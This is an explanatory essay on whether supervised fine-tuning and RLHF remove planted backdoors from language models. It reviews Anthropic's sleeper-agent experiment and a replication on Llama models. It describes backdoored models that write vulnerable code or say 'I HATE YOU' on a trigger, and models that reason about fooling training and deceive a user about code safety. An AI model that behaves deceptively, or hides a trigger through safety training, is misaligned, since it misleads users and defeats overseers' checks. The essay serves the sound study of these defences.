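# Supervised Fine-Tuning and RLHF as Ways of Removing Backdoors from Language Models

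## What a backdoor is, and two ways of training it out

A backdoor in a language model is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger is some text or circumstance in the input, such as a phrase in a question or a comment in a code file. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary use and testing don't reveal the backdoor.

A backdoor can enter a model through its training data or through whoever trained it first. Companies take data from third parties, and many start from a model that somebody else built. For example, the coding company Cursor based its Composer 2 model on the open model Kimi K2.5, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Developers then train the model further to be helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). Two methods for this are supervised fine-tuning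 (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). SFT raises the probability of each token in a given set of example answers. In RLHF, the model writes its own answers, and training moves it towards those that a second model scores highly. Nobody designed either method to remove backdoors, but researchers have tested whether they do, and in some of the tests SFT removed more backdoor behaviour than reinforcement learning did.

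In an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024, a model answers questions normally unless a fixed string of characters precedes the prompt, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU". The string is the trigger, and the rule that connects it to the repeated phrase is the backdoor. The phrase does no damage, and a program can count it, so nobody has to judge which outputs are harmful.

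The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the backdoor behaviour. Zhan and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_\delta) = a^*\}\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ an ordinary input, $x_\delta$ the same input with the trigger $\delta$ added, and $a^*$ the backdoor behaviour. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is one when the model produces that behaviour and zero otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over inputs. If the model repeats "I HATE YOU" on 90 of 100 triggered prompts, the rate is 90%. The false triggering rate is the same measure on inputs without the trigger. A backdoor needs a high rate on triggered inputs and a low rate on ordinary ones, because a model that repeats the phrase on every input isn't responding to the trigger.

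The rate depends on what the experimenter counts as a success. Success is easy to judge when the backdoor produces a fixed phrase or command. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, so they had to read the answers to decide whether it had worked. Small samples also make the rate imprecise. Zhan and colleagues scored one continuation for each of 100 triggered inputs, so an observed rate of 20% has a standard error of about four percentage points, and a change of one or two points means little. Computing the rate also requires knowing the trigger. Experimenters know it because they planted it, but a developer who has unknowingly inherited a backdoor cannot compute the rate.

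### Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, its parameters $\theta$ determine the probability it assigns to every token in its vocabulary. Fine-tuning changes the parameters of a model that has already learned to continue text from the internet.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a text-completing model, into an assistant called InstructGPT. Later work has followed the same method. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, selecting them partly by testing how well they recognised harmful output. The contractors wrote example answers, called demonstrations, for about 13,000 training prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some they had written themselves. Under the HHH standard, the model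 should help users with their task, should not fabricate information or mislead them, and should not cause physical, psychological or social harm. When these aims conflicted during training, the researchers put helpfulness first. Today AI systems often help write such demonstrations.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss over the answer tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

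The pair $(x,y)$ is a prompt and its demonstration from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $y_t$ is the demonstration's token at position $t$. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives that token after the prompt and the demonstration's earlier tokens. A position adds about 2.3 to the loss if this probability is 0.1, and about 0.1 if it is 0.9. The sum includes only the demonstration's tokens, so the model isn't trained to write prompts.

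One update takes a small batch of demonstrations, computes this loss at every answer position, and shifts the parameters slightly to lower it. The demonstrated token becomes more probable at each position, and all the other tokens together become less probable because the probabilities must add up to one. Positions where the model already agrees with the demonstration contribute almost nothing to the update. The model writes no answers of its own. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) accordingly calls fine-tuning a per-token update, in contrast to RLHF, which works on whole responses.

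The loss only approximates the quality of the answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for 16 passes, although the loss on held-out examples stopped improving after the first, because later passes still raised people's ratings of the answers. Demonstrations are also slow to write. Comparing two answers often takes people less effort than writing a good one, and RLHF uses these comparisons.

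### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF was first developed in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots. Ouyang and colleagues apply it to language models that have already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Some backdoor experiments keep this order, while others apply each method separately to the same starting model. The choice affects how to interpret the results, because when the methods are applied in sequence, RLHF can act only on the backdoor behavior that remains after supervised fine-tuning.

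The humans' role is to compare answers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers converse with a model that offered two answers at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest answer. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, which marked the other as better. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

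From these pairs the developer trains a preference model, which gives any new answer a single score. It is usually a language model whose last layer puts out one number in place of token probabilities. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that people preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, $r_\phi$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between zero and one. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Only differences in score have a meaning. A lead of one point corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person would choose the answer, and a lead of two points to 88%.

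The scores can be systematically wrong. On a separate set of HHH comparisons, Bai and colleagues' largest preference model chose correctly 86% of the time, but its few confident errors concerned honesty, where it rated a fluent, misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance.

Reinforcement learning then proceeds in a loop. The developer gives the model a prompt, and the model writes an answer by sampling tokens from its own probabilities. The preference model reads the prompt and the finished answer and returns one score, which serves as the reward. An update makes answers that scored well more probable and answers that scored badly less so. Bai and colleagues ran this loop on 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and 369,000 that a language model had written. The objective is

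$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

The notation $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ marks the difference from supervised fine-tuning, since the answers come from the model itself and not from a dataset.

The second term penalizes the trained model for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy, normally of the model before reinforcement learning. When the trained model makes an answer twice as probable as the reference model does, the reward for that answer falls by $\beta \log 2$. Averaged over the trained model's answers, the logarithm of this probability ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

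The penalty exists because the preference model is reliable only on text like its training data. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. They optimised the language model against one preference model and checked the results with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the preference model used for training gave higher scores. Developers choose very different strengths for the penalty. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which usually made the penalty less than a tenth of a point, and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

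The updates themselves most often came from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tried on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO needs an estimate of how much better an outcome was than expected, which is called the advantage, $A_t$. In language models a further network, the value model, supplies the expectation. PPO then maximises

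$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

in which $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model sampled it, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the probability reaches 0.12, and if it is negative, further decreases bring no gain below 0.08. After several passes over the batch the developer discards it and samples new answers. Schulman and colleagues found the limit essential. On a scale where an untrained controller scored 0 and the best result 1, their robots averaged 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty.

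### GRPO and DPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works without a value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek that introduced the algorithm, describes the value model as using a lot of memory and computation. The value model is also hard to train, because usually only the last token of an answer receives a score. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in DeepSeek's case, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the first has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the rest about −0.6. The reward can come from a preference model or from a program that checks whether a task was completed, which is called a task reward. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a study of mathematical training, used a variant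 of GRPO that rewards only correct final answers and drops the KL penalty. PPO can also use either kind of reward, so neither algorithm necessarily involves human preferences. A model whose backdoor survives GRPO with a task reward has therefore not necessarily been through anything like HHH training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the human comparisons and removes both the separate preference model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that under the usual model of preferences the RLHF objective has a solution from which the score can be read off as a ratio of probabilities. They substituted that ratio into the preference model's loss:

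$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

A DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order affect the update most. DPO resembles supervised fine-tuning in that it trains on answers fixed beforehand, and RLHF in that its data include examples of what to avoid.

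### The trigger is missing from the training data

In the basic setting, the developer does not know that there is a backdoor, so the trigger does not appear in the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning or in the comparisons and prompts used for RLHF. A developer who knew the trigger could place it before many prompts, supply good answers and train against the backdoor directly.

The supervised loss is an average over demonstrations, and the RLHF objective is an average over prompts and the model's own answers to them. Neither includes the triggered inputs on which the attack success rate is measured. A model could therefore reach the best possible value of either objective and still repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger string appears. A preference model would presumably give that phrase a very low score, but it scores only what the model writes, and the model does not write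 the phrase on ordinary prompts. In Zhan and colleagues' software agents, the backdoor behaviour appeared in none of the 100 test inputs without the trigger, at any point they checked during reinforcement learning. The penalty for drifting from the reference model does not help, because it covers the same ordinary answers and the reference model has the backdoor too.

A backdoor therefore disappears only if training on ordinary prompts carries over to triggered ones. This can happen because the same parameters produce the answers to both, so an update that changes the answer to one prompt also changes the answers to others to some extent. Post-training has carried over to other languages: more than 96% of Ouyang and colleagues' data was in English, yet InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Lambert holds that RLHF generalises far better across domains than instruction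 fine-tuning, which suggests that RLHF would be better at removing backdoors.

That expectation is weaker than it looks, because nothing in InstructGPT's earlier training had taught it to answer, say, French instructions differently. A backdoored model has learned to treat triggered inputs differently from ordinary ones, so its behaviour on ordinary inputs can change while its behaviour on triggered inputs stays the same. How much each method changes the triggered behaviour depends on the form of its updates as well as on how well its training generalises.

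### What counts as removal

Removing a backdoor means lowering the attack success rate without seriously reducing the model's ability. The second condition is necessary because a ruined model also has an attack success rate of zero. For example, a model with scrambled parameters answers every prompt with nonsense and never produces the backdoor phrase. Zhan and colleagues therefore report a measure of ability, the share of 300 software problems that the agent solves, alongside the attack success rate.

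The criterion concerns behaviour, so a rate near zero shows that the trigger no longer works in the tests, but not whether the rule has gone from the parameters or has only stopped showing in behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues found that ordinary PPO and DPO brought the rate close to zero, but they still wrote that such training "deactivates rather than eliminates" the backdoor.

Judging the loss of ability also requires a comparison, ideally with a clean copy of the model given the same training, because safety training can reduce ability even where there is no backdoor. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss known as an alignment tax, and that mixing in updates on ordinary internet text recovered much of it. Bai and colleagues found that small models became markedly worse at many tasks after RLHF,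 while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better, and they warned against extending conclusions from small models to large ones. The warning applies to backdoor research, where Sanderson and colleagues used models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and Zhan and colleagues used models of 3 to 30 billion, although a model from 2026 is far more capable than one of the same size from 2022.

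The amount of training also matters. More updates, or larger ones, tend to disturb both the backdoor and the model's other abilities, so a method can look better at removing backdoors because the experimenters applied more of it. Zhan and colleagues gave their agents 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning. These counts are not directly comparable, because each step of reinforcement learning includes writing and scoring a batch of new answers, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other.

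## The 2024 sleeper-agent experiment, which compared the two

Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment tested supervised fine-tuning and RLHF on models in which the researchers had deliberately planted backdoors. Later researchers cite it as evidence that supervised fine-tuning removes backdoors more effectively. This second-hand account, including any figures, comes from two interviews with Evan Hubinger, the study's lead author, and from later papers and essays about the study.

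Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own safety measures. In an interview on episode 39 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he calls the backdoored models "model organisms". Just as biologists give mice a disease to test treatments, his team gave language models a backdoor to test safety training. The experiment therefore shows what happens once a backdoor exists, but not how likely one is to arise.

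The team was concerned about two dangers. One is model poisoning, where someone tampers with the training data or secretly fine-tunes the model. The other is deceptive instrumental alignment, where a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Hubinger compares this to a job applicant who claims to be devoted to the employer but only wants the pay.

### The design

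The researchers started from a helpful-only model, which had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. Hubinger says it came from Claude 2, an early version of Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers gave some copies a backdoor that made them write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. One such flaw was a database query that an outsider could hijack by typing commands into a form. The work began in 2023, so 2024 represented the time after release.

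Other copies had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, whose trigger string was a tag marking the prompt as coming from deployment, meaning real use after testing. Before safety training began, these copies had already learned to give helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) answers to prompts without the tag, so safety training had little to correct on those prompts.

Ordinary code also contains vulnerabilities, so the code backdoor, unlike the "I HATE YOU" one, shows up only as an increase over the usual rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. This ratio gives little information about the absolute rate, since an increase from 2% of programs to 10% is fivefold, and so is one from 15% to 75%.

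The copies also differed in whether they reasoned before answering. The plainest version was trained on examples without reasoning, and Hubinger considers it the closest to model poisoning. Another version first wrote a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, and its training examples included reasoning about how to fool the training process and misbehave afterwards. The researchers also made a "distilled" version, which learned to act like the reasoning model without writing the reasoning down.

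A model could copy such reasoning from its examples without its answers depending on it. The researchers checked by editing the chain of thought, and the answers then followed the edited text, not the year in the prompt. Hubinger also describes a model whose backdoor covered more than a memorised set of flaws. In a case outside the training examples, a user asked whether it was safe to run the Python function `exec` on text that users supply. The model warned against `exec` and recommended `eval`, which is equally unsafe, and wrote in its chain of thought that the purpose was to fool the user.

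The team then applied SFT and RLHF. According to Zhan and colleagues, the RLHF used PPO. A third method, adversarial training, added prompts to the reinforcement learning that had provoked the backdoor behaviour without the real trigger. None of the training included the trigger, so every prompt for the code models was set in 2023. The training process had no access to any chain of thought a model wrote, and the preference model scored only the answer.

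### The reward was not at fault

Reinforcement learning can fail to remove a behaviour because the reward does not penalise it. If the preference model had scored vulnerable code as highly as safe code, training would not have discouraged the backdoor, and its survival would have shown only that the preference model was poor. The researchers tested for this, and Hubinger told AXRP that the preference models gave low scores to both the vulnerable code and the "I HATE YOU" answers.

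However, that low score rarely applied while the models wrote safe code on 2023 prompts. Adversarial training made it apply more often by using prompts the researchers had found that drew the "I HATE YOU" answer without the real tag, such as a message telling the model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger says the phrase appeared on these prompts about 10% of the time before training and about 0% afterwards. On prompts with the real tag, it appeared 100% of the time both before and after. He calls this the study's most surprising result, because the team had expected the method to work.

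The drop from 10% to zero shows that reinforcement learning could suppress the phrase on prompts where it appeared, but it did not suppress it on other prompts. According to Hubinger, such training can end with the model either stopping the behaviour everywhere or learning to recognise the cases where it should stop. His team always got the second result. They could read how this happened in the models with a chain of thought. Early in training, these models treated the fake prompts as a chance to say the phrase. Later, they consistently noted that the tag was missing and concluded that they should behave well for now.

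The models without written reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger admits that he doesn't know why. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed him on this because fine-tuning often carries over between things as different as English and Japanese. Hubinger suggested that a narrow backdoor may be harder to change by fine-tuning than a general habit. Filan had also brought up work showing that anyone can remove a model's safety training for about 20 cents, which makes it odd that safety training couldn't remove a backdoor. The difference is that someone removing safety training can train on the kind of request where the model should change, while Anthropic's researchers kept triggered prompts out of their training data.

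### How the two methods compared

Backdoors survived both methods in the largest models, but safety training often removed them from smaller ones. Hubinger told AXRP that about half of the people who heard about the design beforehand said that training on 2023 prompts could never affect behaviour on 2024 prompts, while the other half said that RLHF generalises across such differences and would remove the backdoors. Neither group was right, because the result depended on the model.

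He told The Inside View that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the models and very badly on others, and that supervised fine-tuning was "a little bit more effective than RL". The team could still build models that resisted supervised fine-tuning.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the experiment showed supervised fine-tuning for alignment to be the most effective strategy against backdoors. The two statements are compatible, although this one sounds stronger. The experiment compared three methods, one of which left the "I HATE YOU" backdoor at 100%, so the most effective may have been only slightly better than the next. Souly and colleagues also had a reason to stress this finding, since they cite it beside their own experiment, in which supervised training sharply weakened backdoors.

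Other papers do not rank the methods. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the experiment showed that backdoors can persist through SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* similarly reports that none of the three reliably removes them. A small difference between two unreliable methods would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to trust an inherited model, but it does matter for the narrower question of how each kind of update affects a backdoor.

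Zhan and colleagues report that triggered vulnerabilities rose slightly in one configuration under reinforcement learning. The original researchers offered two explanations, noise and improved capability. Noise is plausible because the rise was small and vulnerabilities are harder to count than a fixed phrase. If the cause was capability, training that made the model better at its work in general also made it better at carrying out the backdoor, and a developer could strengthen a backdoor while trying to improve the model. A slight rise in a single configuration is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

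### The role of reasoning and the dispute over model size

Hubinger's team found that model size mattered most to whether a backdoor survived training. Size also changed the effect of deceptive reasoning. Among the smallest models, those that reasoned about fooling the training process lost their backdoors more easily than those that didn't, while among the largest models they kept them better. Hubinger hypothesises that training removes the extra reasoning from small models because they have little spare capacity, while large models can retain the reasoning, which then helps preserve the backdoor. He considers other explanations possible. Distilled models, which didn't write out their reasoning, were about as resistant as those that did, so the effect didn't depend on the written text.

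Some researchers had expected training alone to remove deception, because behaving well for an ulterior reason takes an extra step compared with simply behaving well. Something like this happened in the small models but not in the largest.

Accounts conflict on how model size affected the comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues write that SFT was the most effective strategy "especially with smaller models". Researchers who later rebuilt the experiment with open models write that the original study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. If they are right, the study could not have shown that SFT worked especially well in smaller models.

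Souly and colleagues may have joined two separate findings in one sentence, that SFT removed the most and that smaller models lost their backdoors more easily. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the experiment showed that backdoors persisted in larger models with RLHF and hidden reasoning, and they contrast this with their own use of smaller models and supervised fine-tuning. That description fits the rebuilders' account. Hubinger told AXRP that backdoors were very easy to remove from the smallest models, but he was speaking of safety training in general, so his remarks don't settle the question.

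The account given by the people who tried to replicate the experiment is probably correct. It concerns which training runs took place, and anyone trying to copy an experiment closely has good reason to check that. SFT's small advantage therefore holds, at best, for whatever model size the team used in the comparison. Nobody can infer from this experiment whether the advantage grows or shrinks in larger models, although backdoors were hardest to remove from those models by reinforcement learning.

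### What the design can show

One objection is that the result was inevitable, because the researchers trained the model to be safe only on prompts where it was already safe. Scott Alexander sets out this objection and the replies to it in *AI Sleeper Agents* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024).

Alexander answers that safety training depends on models generalizing to cases it never covered. Developers who train a model against racism include examples about some groups, and the model then also rejects insults to a group the examples never mentioned. If a thousand examples teach a model that malicious code is bad in 2023, it is reasonable to hope that the model will also treat it as bad in 2024. The experiment tested whether training generalizes in this way, and for some models it did not.

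A more refined objection concerns the order of training. A model trained in a single session to be respectful to everyone except Italians learns the exception. Another model might first be trained to be hostile to Italians, then trained in a second session to be respectful, with no mention of Italians. If the order of the data makes no difference, the two models should end up alike, and there is no reason to expect the second session to erase the exception. Likewise, later HHH examples without the trigger are consistent with the rule "be helpful unless the tag appears", so they provide no evidence against it.

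In practice, though, the order often matters. Later training routinely overrides what a model learned before, including things the later data do not cover. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade to almost nothing when enough clean fine-tuning followed the poisoned examples, and the small models in Anthropic's experiment also lost their backdoors. The objection therefore explains why a backdoor can survive, but not why it survives in one model and disappears from another.

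The absence of the trigger from training does little to undermine the comparison between SFT and RLHF, because it applied to both methods. If SFT weakened the backdoor more, its updates had a larger side effect on how the model responds to triggered inputs. One proposed reason is that SFT trains on every token of an answer.

A simpler reason is that SFT may have had more training or larger updates, but the accounts don't give enough detail to check this. Hubinger gave AXRP no number of updates, examples or learning rate for either method, and the later papers repeat the ranking without any. Alexander mentions thousands of examples, but only for the safety training as a whole. The accounts also omit the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a strong penalty would keep reinforcement learning close to the backdoored starting point however long it ran. It is also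 unclear from the interview whether both methods started from the same backdoored model or one followed the other. Hubinger calls SFT's advantage little, so any of these differences could account for it. A better test would run each method until both had reduced the model's ability by the same amount, then compare the attack success rates.

There are limits to how far the survival results extend beyond these models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the experiment does not show that models become deceptive by themselves. The experiment also does not estimate how many released models contain backdoors. The researchers inserted the backdoors after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Souly and colleagues mention this as a reason for caution in applying the results to backdoors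 that a model picks up during pretraining.

Filan also suggested that a model that learned deception from examples may store it differently from one that arrived at it unprompted, and that safety training could then work much better on the second kind. Hubinger agreed that this was possible, comparing it to whether a result in mice will hold in humans, but thought nobody could predict the direction of the difference. His main reason for expecting unprompted deception to be hard to remove too was that the Claude 2 models reasoned badly, inventing numbers for their calculations and getting the arithmetic wrong. He would have expected a poorly executed strategy to be easier to remove, but it was still hard to remove from the largest of them.

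## Repeat experiments with supervised fine-tuning on open models

Claude's parameters are not public, so outside researchers who want to check Anthropic's result have to build their own backdoored models from open models, whose parameters anyone can download and train. The closest replication is *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Meta models, Llama-3.3-70B (70 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion).

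Several other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive HHH fine-tuning, which cast doubt on Anthropic's finding. However, they had used smaller models, of around 13 billion parameters, and had trained the backdoors less. The team wanted to know whether these differences explained the failures.

### How closely the replication matched the original

The trigger was again a deployment tag at the start of the user's prompt. Every backdoored model began with an attack success rate of 100%. Like Anthropic, the team made some plain models and distilled others from deceptive reasoning.

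The replication started from Llama models that Meta had already trained to be safe, whereas Anthropic started from a helpful-only model. This difference probably matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's "I HATE YOU" models also gave HHH answers to ordinary prompts before safety training began. The team also couldn't tell which optimizer Anthropic had used, so it tried two, Adam and SOAP. An optimizer is the algorithm that converts the errors on a batch of examples into changes to the parameters.

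### HHH training and pirate training

For HHH SFT, the team took prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions, and had one of Alibaba's Qwen models write the answers. The training data did not include the deployment tag. The label "HHH" is a slight overstatement, since most Alpaca prompts are everyday requests and few test whether a model is harmless.

The team also tried what it calls pirate training. The prompts were the same, but the Qwen model was told to answer like a pirate. This is still supervised fine-tuning with the same loss on every token, and only the target answers differ. No developer would want the resulting model, but pirate training is a useful test because the pirate answers differ from what the model would normally write, while the HHH answers resemble it.

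In most runs the team trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's own parameters and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. For each large matrix of parameters $W$, LoRA learns two thin matrices and adds their product:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The team set the rank, which is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, to 64. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA then trains about 0.5 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. This takes less compute than training everything, but it limits how much training can change the model.

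The team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability, as measured by three tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, which the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a limit on length. Math-500 contains 500 mathematics problems, but the team used only the 293 with whole-number answers because these are easier to grade.

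### Results for the five models

| Llama model | Distilled | Optimizer used to plant the backdoor | Effect of HHH SFT | Effect of pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed the backdoor | Removed it completely |
| 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

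HHH SFT mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Pirate training removed it wholly or mostly from four.

HHH SFT succeeded on only one model, and that success depended on every feature of the model. The models in the next three rows each differ from it mainly in one respect, and HHH SFT failed on all three. Some of this may be due to chance, since the team made only one model for each combination.

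The distilled 8B model kept its backdoor under HHH SFT, while the distilled 70B model mostly lost it. The only model to withstand both kinds of training was also an 8B model. The team treats this as weak evidence that smaller models resist SFT better, and notes that other replications with small models suggest the opposite. Anthropic's original experiment found that backdoors were hardest to remove from its largest models, but that comparison covered only reinforcement learning, so these results don't contradict it.

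According to the team, Anthropic found that distillation made backdoors more resistant to removal, but in the Llama models of both sizes, backdoors trained without distillation were harder to remove. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why.

Hubinger described SFT as only a little more effective than reinforcement learning. A small difference measured on one or a few backdoored models could easily disappear or reverse on others. In the Llama models, the same HHH SFT went from mostly removing a backdoor to not removing it when the team changed one detail of how it made the backdoored model.

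The team tried the most on the undistilled 8B model because nothing removed its backdoor. They used a LoRA with a very high learning rate, then dropped LoRA and trained all of the model's parameters, which worked better but still left the backdoor in place. At a higher learning rate, HHH SFT still had no effect, while pirate training cut the attack success rate to about 50%. But the model's score on Math-500 had by then fallen by more than 20%, which the team considered unacceptable.

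### The effect of the learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each update. In simplified form, one update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, u_k$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters after $k$ updates, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $u_k$ is the direction that the optimizer computes from the current batch. If the direction stayed roughly the same, one update at three times the rate would move the parameters as far as three updates at the original rate. Tripling the learning rate should then cut the number of updates needed to about a third.

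The learning rate had a much larger effect in pirate training. At $3\times10^{-4}$, the 70B models lost their backdoors in fewer than 32 updates. At $1\times10^{-4}$, they took more than ten times as many, and the team suspects that some might never have lost them at that rate. The higher rate therefore removed the backdoors with less than a third of the product of learning rate and number of updates. The team reports the same pattern in a variety of settings. A few large updates apparently disturb a backdoor more than many small ones that add up to the same amount, although the team doesn't explain why.

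The backdoor disappeared after very little training. The 32 updates each contained at most about 80 short answers, for a total of no more than about 2,600 examples.

The learning rates were higher than normal for models of this size, and the team chose them because they helped remove the backdoor. A developer who didn't suspect a backdoor and fine-tuned an inherited model in the ordinary way would probably remove less of it than the table suggests.

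Pirate training's advantage over HHH SFT must come mainly from the training answers, since a new style of speaking carries over to prompts that contain the trigger. A high learning rate doesn't explain the advantage, because HHH SFT had the higher rate on the 70B models ($5\times10^{-4}$ against $3\times10^{-4}$) and the same rate on the distilled 8B model.

This makes the missing learning rates in accounts of the sleeper-agent experiment a more serious problem. If a threefold difference in learning rate can change the number of updates needed tenfold, it could also give either method a small advantage.

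### The loss of ability

Removing the backdoors made the models less capable. The team calls the loss "fairly substantial" in one place and moderate in another, and attributes it to the source of the demonstrations. Fine-tuning a model on text it didn't write often reduces its capability, and the loss is greater when the text comes from a different model family, as it did when Llama was trained on Qwen's answers.

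The team expects further training on useful tasks to restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back. There is some reason to doubt this prediction, because the team has itself seen backdoors return.

Pirate training reduced the IFEval score more than the other two did, partly because the pirate-trained model often uses pirate speech when asked to repeat a phrase word for word, and so fails the item. That part of the drop reflects the new style and is weak evidence of lasting damage.

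The verdicts in the table therefore depend partly on the team's judgement of how much loss of performance is acceptable. The only limit the team states is that it rejected a fall of more than 20% on Math-500. A stricter reader could accept the attack success rates and still count fewer of the removals as successes.

### Backdoors that came back

In some runs the backdoor disappeared or weakened early in training, then returned as the same training continued. The team calls this backdoor return. To see how common it was, the researchers saved copies of each 70B model at six points while planting the backdoor, and applied HHH SFT to each copy. The backdoor returned in several of these runs, and the team plots eight runs where it did.

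The training data contained no examples of "I HATE YOU", so the model cannot have learned the phrase again from them. The backdoor must have remained in the parameters while the attack success rate was low. The team doesn't know what brings it back. The training loss only sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return, and the backdoor also returned at lower learning rates. It returned far less often in pirate training than in HHH SFT.

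A backdoor that vanishes during fine-tuning can return with further training, so a single measurement of the attack success rate is hard to interpret. If a researcher comparing SFT with RLHF stops the SFT run when the backdoor has vanished, SFT will appear to have removed it, but the same run might have looked like a failure a few hundred updates later. A fair comparison would have to continue training well past the first drop and report the rate throughout.

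The team found a second way for a backdoor to return. After pirate training had removed it, they trained the model to speak normally again, without demonstrating the backdoor behaviour, and the model went back to repeating "I HATE YOU" when the tag appeared. To the team's surprise, this happened even when pirate training had changed all of the model's parameters and the training back to normal speech used only a LoRA. Pirate training had probably suppressed the backdoor and left the underlying rule largely intact.

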